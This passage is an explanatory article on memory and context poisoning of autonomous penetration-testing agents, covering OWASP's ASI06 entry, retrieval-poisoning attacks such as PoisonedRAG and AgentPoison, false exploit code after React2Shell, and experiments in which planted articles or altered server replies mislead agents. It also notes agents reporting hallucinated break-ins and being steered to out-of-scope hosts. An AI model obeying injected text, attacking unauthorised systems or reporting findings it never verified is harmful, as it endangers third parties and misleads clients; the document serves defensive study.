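# Memory and context poisoning in autonomous penetration-testing agents

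## Penetration-testing agents and the information they rely on

An autonomous penetration-testing agent is a language model with security tools that plans and carries out an authorised attack on a computer system, so that the owner learns of the system's weaknesses before a real intruder does. In broader exercises, it is called a red-team agent. The agent chooses each step based on the client's brief, published reports on software flaws, the output of its own scans and, in some designs, notes from earlier jobs. Anyone who can insert false or manipulative information into this material can influence what the agent attacks and reports. Inserting such information is called context poisoning. Memory poisoning is the narrower term for cases where the agent saves the information and can read it again in later sessions.

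### The stages of a test

Before a penetration test begins, the client and the testers agree on an engagement, which is one authorised test for one client, with a start, an end and agreed limits. The scope lists the systems, accounts and actions the client has authorised. It is one of the engagement parameters, which also include the permitted techniques, the time window, the rate limits and the conditions for stopping. An agent that attacks a machine outside the scope does so without the owner's permission, so one basic measure of these agents is scope adherence, the share of runs in which an agent takes no out-of-scope action.

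*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026), a survey of such agents and the threats to them, lists six stages of a penetration test. Reconnaissance gathers information about the client's systems. Scanning probes them to find which services respond and which versions they run. Vulnerability identification matches those results against known flaws, and exploitation tries to use one. Post-exploitation determines how far an intruder could get from there, for instance to other machines or to stored data. Reporting tells the client what the testers found. Each stage uses the previous one's output, so an incorrect scan result can end up in the client's report.

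Vulnerability identification relies on threat intelligence, which is reports and data about vulnerabilities, exploits and attackers that help a tester decide what to try. Human testers have long had software to help with this. Nmap scans networks, Metasploit packages exploits, and attack-graph tools such as Cauldron combine scanner output, a network map and an exploit database to work out likely routes of attack. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe such attack-graph systems as rule-based and supervised by people. Bad data could also distort these systems' results, but only through the fields their designers had planned for. A language model can draw conclusions from any text, including flaw descriptions, system logs, source code and the text a network service sends to identify itself. This flexibility is the reason to use a language model, but it also gives an attacker far more places to insert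 misleading text.

LLM penetration-testing systems gradually moved from advising human testers to running tests themselves. *PentestGPT*, an early and much-cited system, could reason about attack strategy and keep track of a test across its stages, but a person still had to run the commands and carry the results back to the model (*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, 2026). *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) similarly distinguishes early copilots, which suggested the next step to a human, from recent agents that carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and post-exploitation themselves. With the copilots, a human saw every piece of evidence before the model did, which was slow but gave the human a chance to notice odd results.

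### How the agent works through a test

An agent works in a loop of observing, planning, acting and updating its notes. For example, it might scan a client's web server and observe the server software's name and version in the output. The model compares the version with the information it has on known flaws and chooses the next check. Software around the model then runs the chosen tool. The agent adds the result to its notes and takes it into account when the loop repeats.

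An agent depends on its notes because a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the surrounding software has to supply the relevant history every time. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a paper on security agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which the prompt holds the goals, the constraints, the earlier observations and a scratchpad for intermediate reasoning. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

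The model often receives the limits of the engagement as text in the same prompt as output from the machines under attack. Early errors also carry into later steps. If a scan reports the wrong software version, the agent plans around that version, runs checks suited to it, and interprets the results as if it were correct.

### Four stores of information

The model's input at any moment comes from four sources, which differ in who can write to them and how long entries last.

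An agent's fixed instructions consist of general rules from the developer, which last until someone changes the software, and engagement parameters from the testing firm, which last until the engagement closes. Nothing on the tested system should be able to change these instructions, but a case involving another kind of agent suggests that this separation can fail. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks), a researcher describes what a Cisco team found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Content from a code repository that a developer had copied could reach the assistant's persistent memory and global configuration, and from there influence the system prompt, the most trusted layer of instructions. Its influence persisted across sessions,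 projects and reboots. Anthropic later removed user memories from the system prompt, which limited that route.

The current context is everything the model receives when it chooses its next action, including the agent's own reasoning, the operator's messages and the output of every tool. Because tool output repeats what the target sent back, the tested system also writes to the context in every ordinary test. Entries last until the session ends or the window fills up. Some agents condense the history. HackSynth, for example, has a component that keeps summarising what has happened so far. Condensing saves space but loses provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what has changed it since. A sentence in a summary may no longer show whether it began as a client's instruction or as text on a web page.

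The current context also includes the running task plan. PentestGPT keeps its plan as a tree of tasks, which Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe as vulnerable to context poisoning. Raw scan output eventually drops out of the context, but a conclusion drawn from it and written into the plan stays there and looks like the agent's own work.

Persistent memory holds entries that an agent saves in one session and can read in later ones. The agent usually writes them, but their content comes from elsewhere. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists four sources: user inputs, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and the consolidation of existing entries. *ElephantAgent* (2026), a paper on agents in general, considers an adversary who bypasses the agent by gaining access to the storage, then alters the memory or restores an older copy that was once valid. An entry lasts until someone deletes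 it, which may be long after the engagement that produced it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) names a penetration-testing agent, CurriculumPT, that works from easier targets to harder ones and reuses stored experience across engagements. In such a design, content from one client's network could affect the agent's behaviour on another's.

Retrieval means selecting stored documents or memory entries and placing them in the model's context. Retrieved documents come from a library outside the model. The library might hold vulnerability reports, tool manuals or descriptions of past attacks. Engineers call this combination of library and model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The library's content comes from whoever publishes the source material and whoever can edit the collection, and a testing firm may never have met most of them. The copy in the context disappears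 when the session ends, but the original stays in the library and is retrieved again whenever a search matches it. A false report in the library can alter how the agent ranks targets.

These differences have largely disappeared by the time the model chooses an action. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, lists the mixing of sources as a weakness. User messages, retrieved content, tool outputs and earlier memory share a single context window with nothing to isolate one from another. Hostile text in that window can affect both the agent's reasoning and what it chooses to save. When the agent later compresses the window into a memory entry, trusted and untrusted material go into the same summary.

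### Four designs compared

Published agents differ in how many of these stores they have. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath compare twenty systems, nine with a single agent and eleven with several, and rate each one's exposure to six categories of attack. The table gives their ratings for a range of designs in four of these categories, omitting the two that concern the training of the underlying model.

| Design | How it works | Text received at run time | Memory and knowledge | Coordination between agents | Tools and execution |
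|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | One agent with a task tree; a person checks its commands | High | Low | Not applicable | Medium |
| HackingBuddyGPT | One agent sending shell commands to a machine | High | Low | Not applicable | High |
| VulnBot | Planner and executor agents with a shared task graph and retrieval | High | High | High | High |
| CAI | Several specialised agents with external tools and plugins | High | High | High | High |

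HackingBuddyGPT is the simplest of the four. A model sends commands over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a remote machine by text, and reads the output. It needs neither persistent memory nor retrieval, so a planted falsehood does not outlast the session. Within the session, the target's reply goes through very little processing before the model issues its next command.

PentestGPT separates overall planning from the writing of individual commands, and a person validates each command before it runs. This validation is the main reason for its middling rating on execution. However, the person is checking actions, so if the task tree contains a false finding, a command based on it can still look reasonable to them.

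VulnBot splits strategy and execution between agents that work from a common task graph, and it draws on retrieved knowledge. If one agent writes an error into the graph, the others then rely on it. CAI works with many base models and connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The survey gives both CAI and xOffense the highest rating in all six categories, and it calls CAI's attack surface the broadest of the frameworks it covers.

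Of the twenty designs, fifteen are rated high for exposure to hostile text at run time and five medium. Exposure through memory and knowledge varies much more, with eight rated high, five medium and seven low. All seven low ratings belong to single-agent systems. This fits the architecture, since an agent without a long-term store can't carry a false entry into a later engagement but still has to read what the target sends.

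Rahul Dev T Y and Nath rated the twenty systems from their published descriptions, without attacking them, and say that the ratings should not be taken for attack success rates. They define "high" as direct exposure with no explicitly reported mitigation, so a team that built a defence but left it out of its paper would score as badly as a team that built none. The survey's separate assessment of defences also seems slightly inconsistent with the exposure ratings. It marks PentestGPT's memory or knowledge as untrusted and unverified, although the survey rates the system's exposure in that category as low and says it has no persistent memory. This may be because the survey credits PentestGPT with retrieval, in which case the concern would be about retrieved documents. The ratings are useful for identifying which attack routes exist in a design, but they don't establish that VulnBot is easier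 to fool than PentestGPT, or by how much.

### The context boundary and who stands outside it

The survey organises threats around three trust boundaries, places where information or control passes from something trustworthy to something that may not be. The model boundary separates the language model from the software built on top of it. The execution boundary separates generated text from real actions such as shell commands. The context boundary, the one that matters for poisoning, separates trusted system instructions from everything supplied from outside while the agent runs: user prompts, observations of the target, retrieved documents and persistent memory.

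That makes the fixed instructions the only trusted store of the four. Persistent memory is untrusted even though the agent wrote it. The running plan should count as untrusted for the same reason, since the agent built it from observations of the target.

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath sort adversaries by what they can reach. A model-level adversary can write to the training data or to the process that adapts the model. An adversary of the agent's architecture interferes with messages between agents or with the tools. The runtime context adversary falls between these two, has no access to the model's parameters, and can only influence what the model receives. This adversary might alter a service's banner (the line of text that identifies the service), have the target send misleading responses, corrupt documentation, or plant an item in a retrieval library or stored memory.

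The survey calls this the most realistic threat to deployed penetration-testing agents because the target is itself an untrusted source of information. Even though the client asked for the test, its systems can contain misleading text written by other people. Somebody may already have broken into part of the network, which is one of the things a test is meant to find. Web applications also store text from strangers, such as comments and support tickets, and an agent that examines the application will read it. The runtime adversary needs no special skill in machine learning, only the ability to write text somewhere the agent will later read it.

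The tiers are harder to separate in practice than in theory. When a scanner accurately reports a false banner, the problem belongs to the runtime context, but when someone has tampered with the scanner itself, it belongs to the architecture. The model may receive exactly the same text in both cases, so a defence that examines only the text can't tell whether false information originated with the target or the scanner.

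### False facts, injected instructions and honest mistakes

A false fact can mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything, because the agent accepts the fact as true and reasons from it as usual. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example from a general-purpose agent. A malicious document states that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and the agent saves this to memory. When Alice later asks for data, the agent retrieves the entry and grants her access she isn't authorized to have. The wrong decision comes some time after the false entry was saved, in a run that may have no other errors. For a penetration-testing agent, the counterpart would be a note that a machine belongs to the client when it belongs to someone else.

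Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a talk by one of the leaders of OWASP's work on agents, describes an office assistant asked to summarise an email thread. One message contains hidden text from an attacker, and the assistant goes on to compile earlier emails and attachments and send them outside the organisation. The attack works because the assistant treats the hidden text as if it came from the user, and it doesn't require any false information.

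A penetration-testing agent can introduce false information without any attacker, because models sometimes report things that did not happen. For example, an agent may write in its notes that it gained access to a server when the attempt failed. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath cite research suggesting that some of the reported successes of these agents reflect hallucinated findings rather than genuine exploitation. The remedy is grounded verification, which requires a reported finding to rest on evidence the agent obtained.

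These cases call for different checks. A filter that searches for commands hidden in documents may stop the email attack but will miss the sentence about Alice, which reads like any other record. Tracing provenance would show that the sentence came from an outside document with no authority over permissions. It does much less against the hallucinated break-in, because that entry does come from the agent's own notes. The causes can also be impossible to tell apart from the receiving end. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a defensive agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, after which other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the network. According to his slide, the cause could be either a hallucination or an injected alert, and the shutdown is the same in both cases.

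### OWASP's definition of memory and context poisoning

The security industry's reference point for deliberate poisoning is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, the sixth entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) published this list of the most serious risks to AI agents on 9 December, with contributions from more than a hundred specialists. In a talk, Sotiropoulos summarises the entry as what happens "when poisoned context or memory steers an agent's future behaviour." According to a table in the same talk, still marked as a release candidate and using the title Memory & Context Injection, "Adversaries poison RAG stores, memory, or context windows to plant false knowledge", bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden or risky behaviour, across sessions or across agents.

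The ASI06 definition covers both the short-term context window and long-term stores, in which Sotiropoulos includes summaries, retrieval entries, cached state and outputs saved for a later step. In each case, the agent treats the planted content as trustworthy in a later task. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) also emphasise behaviour that changes long after the first contact. An instruction that takes over the agent's goal immediately, like the one in the email thread, falls under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, but the same text could count under both entries if the agent also saved it. ASI06 excludes honest mistakes because it presupposes an adversary.

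MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques against AI, divides the subject similarly. It defines the technique as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions. One sub-technique covers memory, and another covers the thread, meaning the earlier messages in an ongoing conversation. For a penetration-testing agent, the thread is the current engagement, and memory is whatever the agent carries into the next engagement.

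OWASP's own examples, including the Claude Code case, come from general-purpose products. In another, which Sotiropoulos uses to explain ASI06, an attacker got text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant, and weeks later the assistant was still giving wrong answers and acting as the attacker wanted.

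## How corrupted threat intelligence changes target selection

A penetration-testing agent usually has more machines and possible flaws to try than it has time for, so it has to prioritize. It does this based partly on its own scans and partly on what other people have published about the software it finds. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath's threat model includes an attacker who wants to point an agent's offensive abilities at unexpected targets. The attacker could attempt this by publishing false threat intelligence, without access to the agent or the client's network.

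### Who can publish to each source

Some agents search outside sources during a test, while others work from a library that a developer compiled beforehand. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that use such a library to find and exploit flaws. Its developers compiled the library from the website of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weakness types, and say a search engine could replace it. The agents would then have fresher information, but they would also read pages that anyone could have written.

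*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) describes most of the public sources and the organisations behind them. The last column of the table is inferred from what each source supplies.

| Source | Who can publish | What a false entry could change |
|---|---|---|
| CVE, the standard public catalogue of known flaws | 506 authorised bodies, including software vendors and national response teams | Whether the agent believes a flaw exists, and in which versions |
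| National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE entries | NIST, the US standards institute | Which of the client's machines the agent matches to a flaw |
| Lists of flaws that attackers have exploited | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and private firms such as VulnCheck | Which flaws the agent treats as proven and tries first |
| Exploit-likelihood scores (EPSS) | FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, although outsiders can affect the inputs | The order in which the agent tries flaws |
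| Vendor advisories | The maker of the software | Whether the agent thinks a patch has closed the flaw |
| Public exploit code | Any account holder on GitHub; community members on Exploit-DB, where reviewers verify some entries | Whether the agent thinks it has a working method |
| Shared threat reports and searchable collections | Community members on platforms such as AlienVault OTX; for a private library, its editors and the writers of the documents | Any of the above |

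A flaw can receive a CVE number without anyone verifying that it is real, but in a survey that Akhoundali and colleagues cite, 54% of the researchers surveyed thought verification was required. Many CVE entries also lack detail. NIST has put off adding it for 94,568 of about 332,000 flaws, and in 2026 it announced that it would add detail only for flaws that are on CISA's list, in software used by the federal government, or in software on a list of critical software. An agent that looks up any other flaw may have to rely on less official sources.

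Errors in the catalogue can hide real flaws as well as add false ones. CVE-2024-21683 was marked "rejected", which normally tells people to ignore an entry, until the flaw turned up in leaked internal chats of the Black Basta ransomware group. Its status changed to "published" on 15 March 2025. In another case, a company became an authorised CVE publisher and rejected the entry for a flaw in its own product. The catalogue eventually published that entry in September 2025. An agent that skipped rejected entries would have missed both flaws. Neither case is evidence of poisoning, but both show that even a source that restricts who can publish can lead a tester to miss a real weakness.

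Lists of exploited flaws are harder to corrupt because inclusion usually requires credible evidence. They are also short, with 1,513 entries in CISA's list and 4,599 in VulnCheck's in February 2026. CISA updates its list by hand, mostly on US working days, and VulnCheck doesn't fully disclose its sources. A flaw's absence from either list is therefore weak evidence that an attack on it would fail.

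The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include keywords in the flaw's description, mentions of the flaw online and publicly available exploit code. Outsiders can write all three. The score also doesn't account for the defences on a particular network, so even if nobody has tampered with its inputs, it doesn't tell an agent the chance of breaking into a given server.

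*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) names manipulation of the EPSS model as a concern but leaves it out of scope. The concern is more pressing now because version 5 of EPSS also uses the popularity of exploit code on GitHub. Akhoundali and colleagues designed the original popularity measure, which counts each GitHub user once per flaw. For technical reasons, the EPSS version counts all stars, forks and watches without checking whether they come from different users. The researchers warn that fake stars could make unimportant flaws look popular, though GitHub removes fake stars and accounts, which limits the effect over time. It is unknown how far fake stars could move an EPSS score, because the model uses hundreds of variables.

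Sources that anyone can write to are also the quickest to cover new flaws. In 2025, the median gap between a CVE entry's publication and the first related exploit on GitHub was one day, down from six days in 2023 and 2024. For 1,603 flaws, the exploit appeared at least a day before the entry. An agent testing for a new flaw may therefore find only code from a stranger.

### An illustrative choice between two hosts

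The following example is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real agent. Suppose an agent ranks hosts with the formula

Score = p × v − c

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, v is the value of success and c is the cost of trying. Let v = 10 and c = 1 for every host. Host A has p = 0.30 and scores 2.0, while host B has p = 0.10 and scores 0. The agent starts with A.

Now someone publishes a false report that B's software has an easily exploited flaw. The agent gives the report a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning that it considers such a report nine times as likely if B is exploitable as if B is not. B's initial p of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 1 to 1, so p rises to 0.50 and B's score to 4.0. The agent switches to B, although neither machine has changed.

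A less persuasive report would have been enough, because B overtakes A once B's p exceeds 0.30, which requires a likelihood ratio of only about 3.9.

Copies of the report make the error much larger. If two other websites repeat the report and the agent counts all three versions as independent evidence, it multiplies by 9 three times instead of once.

| What the agent has read about host B | Odds that an attack works | p | Score |
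|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The false report | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| The report and one copy | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| The report and two copies | 81 to 1 | about 0.99 | 8.9 |

The repeated multiplication is valid only if the three publishers reached their conclusions separately. A copy adds no information about B, so the correct number of multiplications is one, and even that assumes the first publisher deserved a ratio of 9. (Ways to discount a doubtful source come later, under validation.)

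Copies of this kind arise without anyone planning them. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, holds a record from 5 December 2025 labelled "published-proof-of-concept". The record's source is a message on a Telegram channel that monitors GitHub, and the message points to a GitHub repository. Nothing suggests that this repository was false, but an agent that searched the database, the channel and GitHub could count one upload as three pieces of evidence.

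A language model may read the reports and pick the machine that looks most promising without ever writing down such a formula, and how it weighted the reports is hard to inspect. The arithmetic still applies to any agent that becomes more confident as more reports agree.

### Four possible outcomes

Host B is an example of attraction to a decoy. The agent spends its time on a machine that has no exploitable flaw, or one that somebody has set up to keep it busy. If the engagement lasts weeks, the agent may still get to host A, but in a two-hour test it may not.

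For the agent to neglect a real weakness, the false report must be about A instead. Suppose a convincing article says that a built-in protection blocks the attack on A's software, and the agent gives the article a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A's chance of success falls from 0.30 to about 0.05 and its score falls to −0.5, so even B now ranks higher. The client may then never learn about the weakness that remains on A.

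The same report can also make the agent stop early. If the agent ends the test when no host scores above zero, it will stop with A at −0.5 and B at 0. This may be worse for the client than a visit to a decoy, which at least leaves failed attempts in the logs, because stopping early produces a short, clean test report that could wrongly reassure them.

A false report can steer the agent towards an out-of-scope system because the formula has no term for permission. If host C belongs to another company and a false report raises its p to 0.60, C scores 5.0 and outranks both of the client's machines. The report might also claim that the client owns C, which could mislead even an agent that considers scope. Engagement limits outside the agent's control can block the resulting action, but the ranking would still be wrong.

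Penetration-testing agents already make some of these mistakes with unsuitable information that nobody planted to mislead them. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, found that entries in an agent's knowledge base could lead it to settle too early on a wrong assumption, keep exploring irrelevant flaws or reject a real route of attack because the knowledge base didn't cover it. In one task, stored examples of password patterns narrowed the agent's guesses. When the researchers removed the examples, the agent found the correct username and password by itself. An attacker who planted misleading entries would be exploiting a weakness that the agents have already shown.

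*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports that web penetration-testing agents suffer from attention drift and fail to locate the right target when their reconnaissance data is unstructured. This makes the effect of poisoning harder to measure, because an agent that goes to the wrong page after reading a false report might have gone there anyway. A convincing experiment therefore needs comparison runs without the false report.

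### From false posts to poisoned document collections

Researchers worried about false threat intelligence before language-model agents existed. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) dealt with Cyber-All-Intel, a system that gathered security information from open sources and converted it into a form automated defences could use. News of a flaw tends to appear first on informal sources such as social media, which made them useful to the system, but they also carry hoaxes and rumours.

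In 2021, Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to write false threat reports, then used the reports to poison a system that extracts facts from such text, according to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites a later evaluation, which concluded that human readers, whatever their background, could not distinguish machine-written threat reports from real ones either.

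PoisonedRAG (2024) applied the idea to document retrieval. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time with five malicious texts inserted for each targeted question. HijackRAG later achieved a similar effect with a single document. AgentPoison targeted both retrieval collections and long-term memory, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. None of these figures comes from a penetration-testing agent choosing a target. PoisonedRAG's 90%, for example, measures wrong answers to questions.

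Such small amounts can be enough because retrieval systems rank documents by relevance to the query, not by trustworthiness. A false document about the subject of the query can outrank a reliable one that mentions it in passing. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) adds that the risk is greater where several agents share one collection, as they do in many newer penetration-testing designs.

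PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the question in advance. This is difficult with a general assistant, since people can ask it anything, but probably easier with a penetration-testing agent. An agent that has just identified a piece of software is likely to search for its name, its version or the CVE number of a known flaw. The 2026 paper on policy-aware systems describes an attack without this requirement, in which poisoned rules rank highly across all the types of question an operator might ask.

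An attacker may only need to change words in an existing document. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) reports an experiment on a system that analyses attacks against internet-connected devices. After researchers replaced individual words in the attack descriptions that the system retrieved, the quality of ChatGPT-5 Thinking's analyses and recommended countermeasures fell consistently. The system was a defensive tool, but a penetration-testing agent may read similar descriptions when it decides what to try.

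The tests that Jia and colleagues ran with threat intelligence come closer to target selection. In one, a fictional attacker publishes a blog post declaring a new web domain harmless, then uses the domain to spread malware. The system searched a collection of about 300 excerpts, mostly from threat reports and news, which contained nothing else about the domain. When the researchers asked about the domain, the system ranked the attacker's post first, with a similarity score of 0.84, and the model answered that the domain was benign. After they added their defence, a legitimate document with a score of 0.68 ranked first.

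Jia and colleagues also tried to outweigh established facts with false information. For each of five questions about known hacking groups, they added ten false excerpts to the collection. For one question, the system then retrieved only false excerpts, even though accurate material about the group was available. The researchers call their test cases illustrative and not statistically meaningful, and the system only answers analysts' questions and does not carry out attacks. A penetration-testing agent that accepted the blog post as true might remove the domain from its list of targets, but the researchers did not test this.

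### False exploit code after React2Shell

The best-documented recent flood of bad exploit code followed the December 2025 disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in the server-side part of React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported it privately to Meta on 29 November and that the public disclosure and patch followed on 3 December. A genuine exploit began to circulate about 30 hours later.

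Almost none of the exploit code available during those 30 hours worked. VulnCheck, which reviews exploits by hand before adding them to its database, describes the first wave as AI-generated code that didn't work. Useful versions began to appear only after a researcher published a working exploit on the afternoon of 4 December. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that a working version was public by 4:30 that afternoon, US Eastern time. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities at 10 the next morning. An agent that searched for exploit code on the evening of 3 December would have found many results, but probably none that worked.

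Unreliable exploits kept appearing after the real one came out. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and blocked 127, so about half of those it reviewed were unfit for use. Trend Micro counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality around the same time.

Akhoundali and colleagues reported a much lower noise rate of 1%, after one of them examined a random sample of 200 CVE-linked GitHub repositories from 2018 to 2026. But they were measuring public interest in a flaw, so they counted a repository as valid if it had anything to do with that flaw, even if it contained no functional code. VulnCheck assessed whether the exploit was good enough to give to customers, which is the relevant test for an agent that intends to run the code. However, React2Shell was an unusually chaotic case, and half is unlikely to be the normal rate.

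Faulty exploit code can hide a real vulnerability. According to the security company Cyble, many of the public exploits assumed that a server exposed certain software modules that never appear in real deployments. Attackers ran them against large parts of the internet anyway, and sometimes hit an unusual configuration where they worked. But if a penetration-testing agent runs one of these exploits against a vulnerable server and it fails, the agent may conclude that the server is safe.

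People were also confused about which servers were at risk. Miggo, another security company, says unvalidated exploits and AI-generated explanations led teams to "plausible but wrong" theories. The flaw affected any server that processed requests for React Server Components, even if its developers had defined no Server Functions, the routines a browser can call on the server. It did not affect older setups that generate pages on the server without processing such requests. An agent that assumed only servers with Server Functions were vulnerable would skip vulnerable machines, and one that treated all server-side React as vulnerable would waste time on safe ones.

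Cyble, Miggo and VulnCheck all sell products that promise to sort good information from bad, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the bad. But VulnCheck's account of when the first working exploit appeared agrees with Rapid7's and Davidson's. None of these companies reports that the false code led a penetration-testing agent to choose the wrong target, and most of the code seems to have been careless rather than deliberately deceptive.

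Some fake exploits are designed to cause harm, usually to the person who runs them. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) examined GitHub repositories that are advertised as educational, including exploit demonstrations, and can contain malware. Akhoundali and colleagues cite other research on fake exploits that compromise the user's machine. If an autonomous agent runs one, it puts the testing firm's computer at risk, along with any client data stored there.

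### The nearest controlled test

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested whether one false article could change how a security agent attacks. They wrote articles that looked like ordinary accounts of how someone had exploited a flaw, but each was built around a false claim. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write. They then gave an agent with retrieval a series of capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They counted an article as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that article.

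In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the false article directly, along with the challenge files. The agents rejected some claims and adopted others. When they adopted one, they changed their plan of attack or explained why a real flaw wasn't worth pursuing. With no accurate competing article, Claude adopted the false claim in five out of five challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each did so in nine out of nine. These perfect scores need some caution because the full set had eleven challenges, and Park and colleagues used the other model families to cross-check selected results. Nine out of nine therefore isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.3 would believe a false article in general.

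In four of the nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real vulnerability. In three, it pursued an attack path that didn't exist or didn't work. Park and colleagues call this "target deflection". The name could mislead, because the agent switched between attack methods on one system, not between machines. In the remaining two, it identified the right type of flaw but used a faulty method.

In a more realistic version, the researchers put the false articles in a library of 8,651 security write-ups and let the agent search it and use its tools. When the attack succeeded, the false article ranked at or near the top of the search results. When it failed, the agent had often read the article but rejected it. In one challenge, for example, the agent found code that contradicted the article. In another, the agent believed a false claim about an outside component whose behaviour the available files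 didn't show. The researchers removed accurate competing articles from the library where necessary, so these results apply to cases where the false articles face little competition from accurate ones.

Park and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The model rejected all three claims about well-known flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021. It adopted seven of the eight claims about flaws disclosed after its training data ended, including a React2Shell claim about a protection in a framework built on React. The eighth claim was about a flaw in the database software Redis. An earlier model had adopted that claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

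The researchers' explanation is that an agent rejects a false claim when it can refute it, either by checking the code in front of it or by drawing on what the model already knows. Agents often can't do either for claims about how software behaves when it runs, and every model tested adopted those claims. However, for the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned claims to these categories partly by looking at whether the agent had adopted them, so the match between category and result is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand would be. The result for well-known flaws doesn't depend on the categories, and it fits the events of December 2025, when only bad exploits were available for the first 30 hours.

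It is unclear how well this carries over to a full penetration test. An agent in a real engagement could check the exact software version on the live target or try the attack that the article dismisses, which should make it harder to fool. However, Park and colleagues report that none of their agents attempted such checks when a claim called for them. Newer models might do so more often, and they will recognise some of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had never seen.

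No published experiment appears to have tested whether poisoned intelligence makes a penetration-testing agent attack a different host. The inference that an agent would switch from host A to host B rests on the finding that false articles change which flaw it pursues on a single system, and on the assumption that it compares machines much as it compares flaws. That assumption seems reasonable, since an agent that wrongly dismisses the only known flaw on a machine has little reason to keep attacking that machine. The inference that an agent would move to an out-of-scope system is weaker, because the challenges gave the agent one target at a time and included no other company's machine.

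## What agents do when the tested system returns false evidence

An agent that doubts a published report can ignore it or check it against the live target. The target's replies can also be false, but the agent can't do its job without them. To test a login page, for example, it has to send requests to the page and read the responses.

The agent uses each reply from the tested system to decide what to try next, and may also cite it as evidence for a finding in the client's report. If a server returns an error message after a successful break-in, the agent will probably move on to something else and have no evidence of the break-in to show the client. A false reply can also make the agent report a flaw that doesn't exist.

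An intruder already inside the client's network may falsify the tested system's replies to hide the flaw they used. The client's security team may also run honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can watch them, without telling the testers where they are. Replies can also carry instructions to the agent. *Say Shibboleth*, a 2026 paper on identifying the models behind automated attacks, cites Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), who showed that a malicious web server could hijack an AI penetration-testing agent through the content it returned.

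### How ATOBench alters the evidence

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how false replies affect a penetration-testing agent's findings. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop from OWASP. A proxy between the agent and the shop passed on every request unchanged, and the shop carried it out as usual. The proxy then returned the shop's reply to the agent, either as it was or altered.

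The change came after the shop had carried out the request, so it did not affect whether an attack worked. It altered only the agent's view of the shop's data and flaws. The researchers therefore knew that any flaw an agent failed to report was still there.

Each alteration has three parts. A selector *q* picks out the replies that qualify, a transform *g* makes the change, and an application rule *d* limits how often it happens. If the agent takes action *a* and the shop returns reply *o*, then:

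Visible reply = g(a, o) if q(a, o) = 1 and d(k) = 1; otherwise o

Here *k* is the number of qualifying replies so far. The formula doesn't depend on which model is running or what the agent has concluded, so this deception is cruder than that of a person who watches the agent and adapts.

Chen and colleagues paired every altered run with a normal run that used the same model, prompt, tools and budget, and a freshly reset copy of the shop. The normal run also went through the proxy, which passed on the shop's replies unchanged. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), few studies of deception compare a system that uses it with an equally well-secured system that doesn't.

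The researchers tested three types of evidence. The first was proof of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands through a form field. In the altered runs, the proxy replaced a successful attack's result with a failed login or an empty search page.

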